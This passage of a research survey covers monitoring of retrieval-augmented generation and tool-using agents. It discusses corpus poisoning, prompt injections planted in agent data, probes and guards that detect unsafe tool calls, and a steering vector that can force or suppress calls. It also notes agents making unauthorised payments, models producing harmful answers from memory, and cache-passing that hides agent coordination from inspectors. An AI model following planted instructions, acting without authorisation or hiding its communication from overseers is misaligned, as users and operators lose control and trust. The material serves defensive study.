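Longer vectors generally helped, and Weller and colleagues attribute the poor results largely to dimension, but their own experiments suggest another cause. When they adjusted the vectors directly, without a text encoder, 12 dimensions were enough to return every pair of the 46 documents. Promptriever uses 4,096 dimensions and still missed almost half of the correct documents in the small version.

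In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and calculated, for each query, a vector that would rank its correct documents as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, real-world questions and reasoning tasks, these vectors could achieve a recall of at least 95%. The actual query encoders rarely exceeded 50% and often fell below 25%. The calculated vectors set an optimistic upper limit, because finding them required the correct answers, which no encoder has. But they show that the document vectors usually allow the right result, and that the encoders put the query vector in the wrong place.

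Training on similar questions did not fix this for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. After fine-tuning, it found every correct document for LIMIT's training questions but only 6.8% for new ones, even though all 46 relevant documents had appeared in training. A fine-tuned version of GTE-ModernColBERT, which compares texts token by token, found 99.8%, so at least one kind of embedding model can now do well on LIMIT.

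Dimension can still matter when patterns of relevance are unusual. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed a family of tasks for which single vectors would need to be exponentially large, while sets of several vectors could stay a manageable size. Fine-tuning barely improved the single-vector models on a benchmark based on these tasks.

An auditor who logs the top 100 candidates instead of the five that reach the prompt can still miss most of the correct documents. On LIMIT, even the best single-vector model placed fewer than a fifth of them in its top 100. Running a keyword search alongside would find most of them, but only when the question and the document use the same words. In a version of the small test that replaced words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by almost 90%.

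### Predicting what a retriever will miss

The stored vectors themselves can give some warning. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how easily eight retrievers could find particular people, places and other entities. They took related pairs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as a church and the architectural style it was built in. Each entity's first Wikipedia paragraph served as its text. The researchers used the style's paragraph as the query and checked whether the church ranked in the top 50 of 800 candidates, where the other 799 had no direct link to the query. The retrieval probability score of entity x is

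RPS(x) = searches in which x reaches the top k ÷ all searches for entities related to x

For Contriever, an older open retriever, the average score was about 0.11, compared with the 0.06 expected from random ranking. If a church has a score of 0.2, the retriever misses it in four out of five searches for related entities.

Taghavi and colleagues then trained a small model for each retriever to predict an entity's score from its vector alone. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.64 to 0.78, so the vectors accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the variation. An engineer could therefore flag at-risk documents before indexing them. To help retrievers find low-scoring entities, the researchers added background information about them and indexed the expanded texts alongside the originals. This raised a standard measure of search quality over the top ten results by an average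 of 4.5 points out of 100.

The score is only a rough guide to real use, because people don't search by pasting in a paragraph about architecture. Entities also differ in how closely they relate to their neighbours in Wikidata, so some low scores may reflect weak relationships rather than a defect in the retriever. The test still reveals documents that the retriever consistently misses, which would rarely appear in a list of retrieved passages.

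### Detecting poisoned passages from activations

A passage can also reach the prompt when it shouldn't. In a poisoning attack, someone adds false texts to the collection and words them so that the retriever ranks them highly for a chosen question. For example, the texts might state that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain.

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, tried to detect such attacks from the generator's activations:

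1. They planted false texts and kept the cases in which the generator gave the attacker's answer. For comparison, they collected correct answers based on clean passages.
2. For each case, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt in every layer, just before the generator began its answer.
3. They trained a network to map these records to new vectors, with cases of the same kind close together and cases of different kinds far apart.
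4. To classify a new case, they gave it the label of the nearest of 100 labelled examples.

Across five language models and three sets of questions, RevPRAG caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. It worked about as well when only one of the five passages was false. The table compares it with other detectors on Llama3-8B. Each cell gives the share of poisoned cases caught, followed by the share of clean cases flagged.

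| Detector | What it reads | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | Activations | 98.6%, 0.9% | 97.3%, 1.7% | 97.8%, 1.1% |
| LLM Factoscope | Activations and output probabilities | 94.9%, 3.3% | 93.9%, 2.1% | 94.5%, 2.8% |
| RoBERTa | Passage text | 97.7%, 6.3% | 95.6%, 1.8% | 94.6%, 7.0% |
| Discern | Passage text | 81.0%, 11.2% | 81.7%, 10.1% | 79.5%, 10.1% |

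RoBERTa, a small text classifier with no access to the generator, caught nearly as many attacks as the detector that used the generator's activations. The activations mainly reduced false alarms, by a factor of six or seven on two of the datasets and hardly at all on HotpotQA.

Tan and colleagues argue that their method evaluates the answer, whereas text classifiers evaluate the input. Their data can't separate the two, because every poisoned case had both false passages and the attacker's answer, and every clean case had neither. A detector that only recognised false passages in the prompt (exposure) would score just as well as one that recognised when the generator was about to repeat them (commitment). To distinguish them, the data would need to include cases in which the generator receives a false passage and still answers correctly.

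Later work examines other signals of an attack. According to *When Context Bites* (2026), a generator under attack concentrates its attention on the poisoned documents instead of spreading it across the relevant ones. Its answers also often have higher average token probabilities than clean answers, so a monitor that looks only for low confidence would miss them. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) describes a detection method that needs no labelled attacks. The generator summarises the retrieved documents, and a statistical test checks whether the generator's activations, its uncertainty or the summary's embedding differ sharply from those for clean documents.

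### Finding the false passage without activations

Other methods do not read the generator's internal states. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the retriever to find the words that contribute most to a passage's similarity score. They hide those words and use a separate language model to estimate how likely each one is in that position. Words that an attacker inserted to raise the score tend to be improbable, and the filter removed more than 90% of poisoned content. Fluent misinformation written by a language model might contain few such words. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) addresses attacks in which several generated documents support the same false answer. Its method finds the tokens that most influence the generator's prediction and raises an alarm if the same ones recur across documents.

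Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, work from outputs alone. They generate several answers to the same question and measure how much their meanings vary, a quantity called semantic entropy. The influence score of document i is

IS(i) = entropy with all documents − entropy with only document i

In 3,000 cases where a false document had led to a wrong answer, that document had the highest score 86% of the time. Picking one of the five documents at random would identify it 20% of the time.

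For a given question, the first term of the formula is the same for every document, so the ranking depends only on how consistent the generator's answers are when it reads each document by itself. A document that plainly states one answer will therefore rank high. Attackers write false documents this way, but a clear, truthful document might rank equally high. Asking the generator which document was poisoned worked 73% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The influence score beat this in every comparison, by an average of about four percentage points.

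### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

A false passage about Mount Fuji conflicts with what most language models learned in training. Tran and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's internal states show signs of such a conflict, and of which source the model will follow, before the final answer. This could explain part of RevPRAG's success, since its poisoned cases combine false passages with answers a model may have learned are wrong.

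A conflict signal would not show an auditor which source is right. Companies use retrieval largely because a model's knowledge goes out of date, so a correct new document will often contradict it. An auditor can also run a simple test without activations by asking the question with and without the passages and comparing the answers. Neither this test nor a probe for conflict is likely to help with private facts, such as the account number on a supplier's invoice, because the model has no earlier knowledge for the passage to contradict.

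### Harmless passages and harmful answers

Even a collection with no planted texts can change how safely a model behaves. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without the passages and 9.2% of the time with them.

Unsafe passages explain only a small part of the increase. Two language models checked the passages for harmful answers, and 94.7% of the sets contained nothing that both flagged. Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with these safe sets, which accounted for about four-fifths of its unsafe answers. Nine of the eleven models gave unsafe answers more often with safe passages than with none, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. In one case, a model turned a passage about how police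 track vehicles with GPS into advice on avoiding pursuit. In others, it added harmful information from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested the causes more directly by choosing the passages themselves. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

- No passages.
- An "oracle" passage, a Wikipedia article that contains at least part of the harmful answer.
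- On-topic passages, usually three articles on a related subject that do not contain the answer.
- Random passages, usually three articles on harmless and unrelated subjects, such as climate change and birds.

The table shows how often each model's answer included the specific harmful information that the question asked for.

| Model | No passages | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
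| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers vote on whether each answer was harmful. Every model gave harmful answers most often with the oracle passage and least often with random ones. With on-topic passages, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about the same as with no passages, or lower. Phi's rate rose slightly but remained very low, and only Qwen's rose clearly.

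So harmless passages reduce safety much less consistently than An and colleagues' results suggest. The two studies used different models and questions, but their different definitions of a safe passage may matter more. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if a language model judged that its on-topic passages lacked the information needed to answer it. An and colleagues used whatever passages the search returned and counted one as unsafe only if two judges agreed that it was, so some of their safe sets may have contained useful fragments of a harmful answer.

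The low rates with random passages are weak evidence that safety training worked, because the models often declined for lack of an answer in the documents, not because the request was dangerous. A user who found a better document might get a different response.

An inspector who read only the passages would have had trouble with both kinds. The oracle passages were ordinary encyclopedia articles, harmful only in combination with the question, so a filter would need to see the question as well. The on-topic passages did not contain the answer, yet they made Qwen more harmful while leaving Llama's behaviour roughly unchanged. In one example, Qwen refused a dangerous question when it had no passages. When it received on-topic passages, it said they did not contain the information, then gave instructions from its own knowledge. The passages contained nothing for a filter to remove, but a filter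 on the answer could have caught the instructions without access to Qwen's activations.

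## Tool-using agents and the states behind their tool calls

A language model working as an agent may make a payment or delete a file, so any check has to happen before the tool runs. A guard model can read the record of the run so far: the request, the tool descriptions, the calls and their results. Alternatively, a probe can read the agent's hidden states just before the agent writes the call.

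### Guards that miss a change in the tool

Jiao and Anderson (*Agent Safety from Within*, 2026) tested which evidence a guard retains when it reduces a long record to one verdict. They distinguish harmful content, which is explicit in at least one message, from unsafe tool use, which depends on how an action fits the rest of the record. Suppose a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it. The call has the right supplier and amount, and no message looks harmful, but nobody authorised the payment.

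To isolate unsafe tool use, the researchers took 180 pairs of records from TraceSafe, a benchmark of tool-calling runs. The records in a pair have identical messages and final calls, and differ only in the called tool's schema, the description of the arguments the tool takes. In one pair, the agent passes a user's password to a login function. The safe record's schema names the parameters "username" and "password" and describes both, while the unsafe record's schema names them "u" and "p" and describes neither, so nothing shows which parameter takes the password. For harmful content, the researchers used 258 pairs from HAICOSYSTEM, a simulator of agents and users. The records in a pair share a scenario and tools, but the agent responds safely in one and harmfully in the other.

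The test covered three open guards: Qwen3Guard-4B, LlamaGuard3-8B and AgentDoG-4B, which specialises in agent records. Each record's score was the guard's logit for "unsafe" minus its logit for "safe", so a badly placed threshold could not affect the result. Rank accuracy is the share of pairs in which the unsafe record gets the higher score, and guessing gives 0.5. All three guards had a rank accuracy above 0.7 on harmful content, but none did better than chance on unsafe tool use.

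The researchers then looked for the same distinction inside the models. At each layer they calculated

v = average of (h_unsafe − h_safe) over the pairs, scaled to length 1

where h is the state at the last token, and scored each record by the product v · h. They always tested v on pairs that they had not used to estimate it. On the tool-use pairs, rank accuracy reached 0.94 in the guards and 0.98 in the general-purpose models from which developers had built them. It peaked in intermediate layers and declined towards the final one, where the guard produces its verdict.

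To test whether v simply detects a damaged schema, the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, rank accuracy was 0.981 for the original pairs and 0.544 for the control, so the state depends on whether the agent used the vague tool.

These figures are easy to overrate. Each comparison is between two nearly identical records, so a tiny but consistent shift in the state is enough for high rank accuracy, even if differences between unrelated records would hide it. The direction v also comes from labelled examples of this kind of edit, while the guards were used as released. The label is debatable too. Jiao and Anderson did not rerun the agents after the edit, so "unsafe" means that the benchmark's designers consider a vague schema hazardous. A guard that accepts an ordinary login despite terse parameter names has arguably made only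 a minor mistake. The pairs do not cover the more worrying case of the unauthorised payment. For harmful content, the internal score peaked at only 0.733 in Qwen3-4B, close to what the guards' verdicts achieved.

The directions for the two kinds of harm were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine close to zero through most layers. When pairs of the same kind were split into two halves, the directions from each half had a cosine of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so noisy estimates don't explain the near-zero cosine between the two kinds. A probe trained on harmful content would therefore be poor at detecting unsafe tool use.

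The two benchmarks could explain part of the difference, so Jiao and Anderson repeated the comparison within a third, ATBench, after removing the direction that separates unsafe records in general from harmless ones. Probes then scored an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the kind of harm they were trained on and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. This control is weaker than it looks. If the removed direction is the difference between the average unsafe state and the average harmless state, then after removal the averages for the two kinds of harm must lie on opposite sides of the harmless average. A probe for one kind would then tend to score below 0.5 on the other, however the model represents them.

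### What training does to the verdict

Jiao and Anderson used their findings to build TACIT, a detector that runs the written record through a frozen general-purpose model and classifies that model's states rather than the agent's. For one benchmark, the records came from five other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. Anyone with the record and an open model could therefore use this method without access to the agent.

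The simplest version is a linear probe with 5,121 trained parameters. A refined version combines selected values from many layers. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, which AgentDoG's developers also started from. Each score is the mean over six benchmarks of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe records. For the last column, the researchers trained TACIT on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth.

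| Detector | Trained on part of every benchmark | Tested on an unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B, the best released guard | 62.3 (as released) | 61.1 (as released) |
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Refined readout of the frozen model | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, its own verdict | 84.2 | – |
| Fine-tuned model, linear probe | 84.3 | – |
| Fine-tuned model, refined readout | 86.5 | – |

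Most of the probe's lead over AgentDoG disappears on unseen benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B as the frozen model, the linear probe scored 58.3 on these benchmarks, below AgentDoG, and the refined version scored 63.5. A little of the lead in the first column also comes from AgentDoG's threshold, since adjusting the threshold for each benchmark raised its score from 62.3 to 65.5.

The risk of relying on a probe trained on other hazards is clearest with TraceSafe, the source of the tool-use pairs. The linear probe on Qwen scored 77.5 when its training data included TraceSafe and 41.7 when it didn't. The refined version reached only 48.3 without it, and random guessing would score about 50. The states contained the information, but a probe trained on other hazards did not detect it. An auditor would need labelled examples of the hazard in question, which are hard to get for hazards nobody has anticipated.

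The fine-tuning results are the most relevant to what an export must lose. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on the same records to answer "safe" or "unsafe". This one-word verdict beat the linear probe on the frozen model and came within two points of the refined readout. On TraceSafe, it scored 89.6, higher than either. So a verdict can express the distinction that the released guards miss if the model is trained to do so. A linear probe on the fine-tuned model did no better than the model's own verdict, although the refined readout still added 2.3 points.

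Speed is therefore the better argument for the probe. It trained in 0.36 hours instead of 2.11 and classified a record in 40 milliseconds, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard, which writes a longer verdict.

Scores were lower on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. A record counts as unsafe only if the agent carries out the planted task. The linear probe scored 65.1 and the refined version 76.9, while a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 45. One of Jiao and Anderson's examples, from another benchmark, suggests why such labels are hard to predict. A patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changes them without permission. TACIT's score was already 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had acted. A monitor with a threshold of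 0.5 would have raised an alarm because of the subject, and would presumably do the same if the agent then referred the patient to a doctor.

### A refusal next to a call

An agent may pass text downstream along with its tool call, and the text can contradict the call. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a web address and a tool that fetches pages. The models called the tool 95% to 100% of the time when asked to summarise the page. When asked to use the same page for something harmful, they called it between 7.8% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In 33.6% of those harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal, so someone reading only the text would have counted the response as a refusal.

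Conversely, Mistral-7B made the fewest calls, but in 59.5% of all cases it gave a harmful answer from memory without making a call. The tool in this experiment could only read web pages, so a refusal after the call might still prevent the harm, but a refusal after a call that sends money does not.

Written refusal and withholding a tool call were only partly connected inside the models. Nawal and colleagues estimated a direction for written refusal from runs without a tool, then shifted the models' states along it at the point where they decide whether to make a call. This changed the call rate in four of the seven models, though the size of the change varied, as did whether the rate rose or fell. Training models to refuse in plain text reduced harmful calls in the cases where the models kept their ordinary use of tools, but did not eliminate them. A probe for refusal is therefore an unreliable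 guide to what an agent will do, and the log is a better way to check whether it made a call than either the probe or a written refusal.

### Exposure and commitment

In the implant example, the detector responds to a situation instead of an action. A detector of planted instructions can likewise respond to exposure (the instruction is in the agent's context) instead of commitment (the agent follows it). The data behind RevPRAG, which detects poisoned passages, could not separate the two. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, collected runs that can, because in some the agent read a planted instruction and ignored it.

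The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 280 office tasks from AgentDojo. Forty had no planted instruction. In 99, the model ignored the planted instruction, and in the other 141 it called a tool that the attacker wanted. Each run had three steps with the call at the third, so a monitor could read the states at the first two steps and raise an alarm before the model made the call.

A probe trained in the obvious way, by contrasting the 141 unsafe runs with all the others, was in practice a detector of planted instructions. It flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the action, but also all 99 runs in which the model ignored the instruction and 18 of the 40 clean runs. It ranked every exposed run above every clean one (AUROC 1.000), but predicted which exposed runs would turn unsafe with an AUROC of only 0.672.

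Sinha then trained new probes on the exposed runs alone, with the 99 safe ones as the contrast. A logistic probe now predicted commitment with an AUROC of 0.853. For comparison, Sinha trained a simple text classifier on the same prompts, and it scored 0.855. The classifier fits a logistic regression to counts of words and word pairs, with more weight on rare ones (TF-IDF).

Both scores may be higher because the same office task appears with several planted instructions. If a model often follows the planted instructions in one task, a classifier can score well by recognising the task. Sinha therefore repeated the test with all runs of a task in either the training data or the test data. The table shows the results of both tests for three models.

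| Model | Activations, tasks mixed | Text, tasks mixed | Activations, tasks separated | Text, tasks separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

With the tasks separated, the activations beat the text baseline by 0.05 in Mistral and by almost nothing in the other two models. A weaker text baseline, naive Bayes, scored 0.673 on Qwen with the tasks separated, which would have made the advantage of internal states look large. A classifier that read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the activations did worse than one that used the activations directly, scoring only 0.570 with the tasks mixed.

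Sinha argues that activations still help with exposure, with transfer to new attacks, and when the visible text is unavailable. For exposure, activations gave an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.908 for the better of the two text classifiers. But Qwen scored 0.985 when Sinha showed it the same text and asked how likely the text was to contain a planted instruction, so a competent reader of the text nearly closes this gap too.

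The results on transfer are mixed. A simple probe, which compares each state with the average safe and unsafe states, scored 0.837 on a set of travel tasks, compared with 0.717 for the text classifier. On attacks with different wording, the text classifier scored higher, 0.794 to 0.756. The travel set had only 15 unsafe runs, and Sinha chose the simple probe as the main one after seeing these results. The logistic probe, which had been the best on the original tasks, fell to 0.684 and 0.572 on the same two tests. The third case needs little testing, because an auditor who has the activations can read only those if someone has removed or withheld the text.

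When asked about itself, Qwen detected exposure to an attack almost perfectly, but it predicted commitment, meaning whether it would comply, with an AUROC of only 0.615. A company that tested such a self-check only on telling attacked runs from clean ones would get excellent results but learn little about which attacks succeed.

Even the retrained probes would raise many false alarms. With a threshold that catches 90% of the commitments, the logistic probe also flagged 34% of the exposed runs in which the model behaved properly, and the text classifier flagged 39%. Checking the call after the model has written it is far more accurate. A rule that compares the tool's name with a list of forbidden tools makes no mistakes in this experiment, because Sinha defined an unsafe run in the same way. If the system holds each call for inspection before running it, predicting the call earlier only saves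 time.

That rule would fail in the invoice chain, where a planted instruction could leave the tool as `send_money` and change only the account. Sinha's definition of commitment excludes such cases, so the experiments don't show whether activations reveal them. An internal signal may be most useful in these cases, since the call looks ordinary unless the checker knows the right account number.

### Why the negative results may not conflict

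Other researchers have reported failures with probes of this kind. Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), as Sinha describes their work, found a direction that separated their constructed examples perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But it did not fire on any of 143 real contexts or 342 other cases in which the model went on to act unsafely. They conclude that such probes detect the situation rather than the action.

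Sinha's explanation is that a probe's training examples determine what it learns, so a probe trained to contrast constructed situations learns to recognise situations. This is plausible but untested on Fomin and colleagues' data. The errors also look different on the surface, since Fomin and colleagues' direction did not activate, while Sinha's first probe flagged everything that contained a planted instruction. Fomin and colleagues' best probe for future behaviour scored 0.801, close to the 0.795 of Sinha's logistic probe on Qwen with the tasks separated, and either score could be considered a failure or a modest success.

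It is also hard to predict what a probe will learn from a careless contrast. In OLMo, the probe trained on unsafe runs against all others predicted both exposure (AUROC 0.957) and commitment (0.785). In Mistral, the same kind of probe predicted commitment well (0.835) but tended to rank exposed runs below clean ones (0.282). Sinha points out that 89% of Mistral's safe training examples contained a planted instruction, which would teach a probe to treat one as a sign of safety. This can't be the whole explanation, because the counts for OLMo give a similar share, 87%.

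### Whether the task needs a tool

A probe on an agent's states might also pick up something unrelated to an attack, such as whether the task needs a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer each task without tools and labelled the task as needing one if the model failed. A linear probe then predicted the label from the states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, higher than most of the figures for commitment.

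The title makes a strong claim for this result. Many of the tasks make it obvious whether a model will need help, because the hard ones involve multiplying numbers in the trillions or looking up invented people. The probe still scored at least 0.83 among tasks of the same difficulty, and it transferred to unfamiliar kinds of task within the same broad category. But the paper mainly compares the probe with the models' own written reasoning, not with a classifier trained on the prompt's text, and Sinha's experiments show how much the choice of baseline can matter.

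The written reasoning was also a weak baseline in some models. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it said it intended to call a tool but never produced a valid call. The model failed to act on its reasoning, but anyone who read the text would have learned what it intended.

Sun and colleagues do show that the models made poor use of the information by default. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the researchers started each reply with a sentence, based on the probe's output, about whether a tool was needed, the six models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. The best alternative with a similar loss of accuracy cut calls by 4.2%.

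Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, applied the idea to longer runs, with financial applications in mind. Their probes read sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to inspect than raw activations but predicted less accurately on data like the training set. The probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed at 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS made no call at 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about 75.5% of these omissions.

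The probe probably detected the need for a tool from the context, regardless of what the model was about to do, so this result may not show that the model registers a need and ignores it. By the counts in its test results, the probe also flagged 74% of all the steps that needed a tool, so omissions did not stand out. The most influential features for GPT-OSS respond to numbers and formal language, which fits this explanation. The monitor can still be useful because a system can compare the predicted need with what the agent does, but a classifier that reads the request might work just as well.

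A second probe graded the risk of the next call as low, medium or high. For GPT-OSS, it was 90.3% accurate, barely better than the 88.8% it would get by always answering "low". However, it found 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

### A vector that switches calls on and off

Probes show that a model's internal states contain information about tool use. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, tested whether the model uses this information. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, which begins every call with a special marker, so its first token shows whether it has decided to call a tool. A single verb can change this decision. The model often calls a tool when asked to "write" a function but tends to answer in text when asked to "discuss" the same function.

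The researchers built 500 pairs of prompts that differ only in such a verb and kept 200 of them for testing. Activation patching showed that by layer 24, at the last position of the prompt, the state determined the outcome. They then used the other 300 pairs to calculate a tool-call vector:

μ = average of (h_write − h_discuss)

where h_write is that state for a prompt with a verb like "write" and h_discuss the state for its partner. Adding μ to the state made the model call a tool on every test prompt that it had answered in text. Subtracting it stopped every call.

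The vector also worked outside programming. Gong and colleagues rescaled it for prompts about web searches, databases and email, and it again switched every decision. The original vector had a weaker effect in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Adding it produced calls at 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the calls. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of the decisions. The drop from 100% to 36.7% in prevented calls suggests that real conversations contain more, or stronger, reasons for calling a tool that this vector does not capture.

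In Qwen3-8B, the part of the prompt that shows the format of a tool call creates a strong tendency to make one. With the full prompt and a neutral request, the average probability of a call was 0.85. Without the format instructions, it was close to zero. Verbs like "discuss" activate features in layers 21 to 23 that suppress this tendency, while verbs like "write" have little effect on it. When the researchers switched off the five strongest of these suppressing features, the model called a tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts. They found the same asymmetry, a default toward calling tools that the wording of the request can suppress, in six other models.

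Nawal and colleagues' results suggest a similar pattern for harmful requests. Replacing the requested action with a neutral phrase changed the rate of tool calls by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for replacing the topic. The effect ranged from about 40 points in one model to a small change in the opposite direction in another.

The vector has limited value for a monitor. It concerns only whether the model calls a tool, so it doesn't distinguish a correct payment from a payment to a thief. It also acts at the position that produces the call marker, so the export reveals the same decision one token later. The vector is mainly useful for control. An operator could subtract it to suppress an agent's tool calls, but, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, someone else could add it to produce calls the user never wanted.

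### Detecting wrong calls

Many bad calls involve no attacker and name a permitted tool, but contain the wrong date or account. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes for such mistakes in 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probes read the state at the last token of the finished call. They separated wrong calls from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.80 in most models and layers, and worked best in the middle to late layers. The baseline was perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. Its AUROC averaged 0.62 in models of about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 in those with 70 billion.

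Probes trained on some types of error also detected others, with scores above 0.75 in many models. Yeats and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the states represent correctness in general. But the probes could get the same result by detecting difficult requests, which probably lead to errors of every type. The test sets were also small. Each model answered 750 questions, 30% of which were used for testing, and the main analysis covers only models that answered more than 80% correctly, so each model's test set contains at most about 45 errors.

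In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) got a much less favourable result. They trained probes on ordinary AgentDojo runs and tested them on ordinary runs and on three kinds of attack. One baseline was entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible tokens while it wrote the call. The table gives the AUROC for ordinary runs and for system override, the attack that hurt the probes most.

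| Model | Ordinary runs, probe | Ordinary runs, entropy | System override, probe | System override, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.575 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.431 | 0.758 |

The 0.431 means the probe tended to rate wrong calls as safer than correct ones. Entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for every model under every condition, including the two attacks not shown. Most of these differences could be due to chance. Of 72 comparisons between the probe and three baselines (entropy and two similar ones), six remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, all from Qwen2.5-14B under system override.

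Bhandari and Lingthep's probes did poorly on ordinary runs, and the attacks can't explain that. A likelier reason is that the probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written the call. They had to predict a mistake the model had not yet made, whereas entropy is calculated from the call itself. Yeats and colleagues' probes read the state after the call, when the wrong account number was already in the context. Bhandari and Lingthep also used only the final layer, which was not the best layer in Yeats and colleagues' study.

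The drop from 0.695 to 0.431 is harder to explain away, because the probe, layer and position were the same in both conditions. Entropy needed no training and barely changed. It also requires no access to hidden states, only token probabilities, which some vendors already return. Entropy is therefore the more realistic alarm for a company that buys its agent through an API, although it would miss a wrong payment if the model assigns its tokens high probability.

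## Agents that exchange caches and messages

An agent may hand its work to another agent instead of calling a tool. In the invoice chain, one agent could read the invoice and brief a second agent to make the payment. The brief is usually text, but the first agent can also pass on its KV cache, the keys and values it stored while reading. An inspector can read the text but not the cache. Even the text may hide a plan if several agents are working together against the operator.

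### Passing a cache in place of a message

Passing text is slow because the sender has to generate it one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it. A receiver that gets a cache can start from computations the sender has already done. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) found in *LCGuard* that a chain of four agents based on Qwen3-4B took 24% as long when the agents passed caches instead of text. The main drawback of caches is their size. As calculated earlier, a 500-token invoice leaves about 65 megabytes of cache in Llama-3-8B.

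Three systems show the main ways to do this:

- LatentMAS uses copies of one model as its agents and places the sender's cache, layer by layer, in front of the receiver's own. The sender can also reason without words by feeding its hidden states back in as input, and the cache then includes entries for those steps.
- Cache-to-Cache (C2C) connects different models. A trained network, the projector, converts the sender's cache into the receiver's format and blends it with the receiver's own cache.
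- KVComm passes on only some layers. It ranks them by how much attention they receive on a set of calibration examples, with an adjustment for depth.

None of these methods leaves a transcript that a person can read. The arguments for accepting this are that exchanging caches is faster and that a cache is claimed to carry "latent thoughts" that text would lose. LatentMAS reports an average gain of 2.8% over a text-based version across nine benchmarks. It also offers a theorem that generating from the cache is equivalent to receiving the sender's outputs directly, but the theorem does not show that the receiver uses what the cache contains.

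### The mismatched-cache test

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested that claim by giving the receiver the wrong cache. This is activation patching at the boundary between two agents. They kept the receiver and its prompt the same and varied only the cache:

- The true cache comes from the sender's work on the same question.
- A mismatched cache comes from the sender's work on a different question in the same batch.
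- An irrelevant cache comes from a sender that read facts in the same format that cannot answer the question.
- A zeroed cache has the right shape but contains only zeros.
- A random cache contains noise with the same average and spread as the true one.

The main measure is the pairing effect,

τ = E[Y | do(C := Cᵢ)] − E[Y | do(C := C_π(i))]

Y is 1 if the receiver answers question i correctly and 0 if not, Cᵢ is the cache for that question, and π shuffles the batch so that no question keeps its own cache. The "do" means the researchers set the cache themselves. Both terms use the same collection of caches, so any difference between them must come from how caches are paired with questions. If the receiver is right 90% of the time with true caches and 89% with mismatched ones, τ is one percentage point, no matter how much lower its accuracy would be with a zeroed cache.

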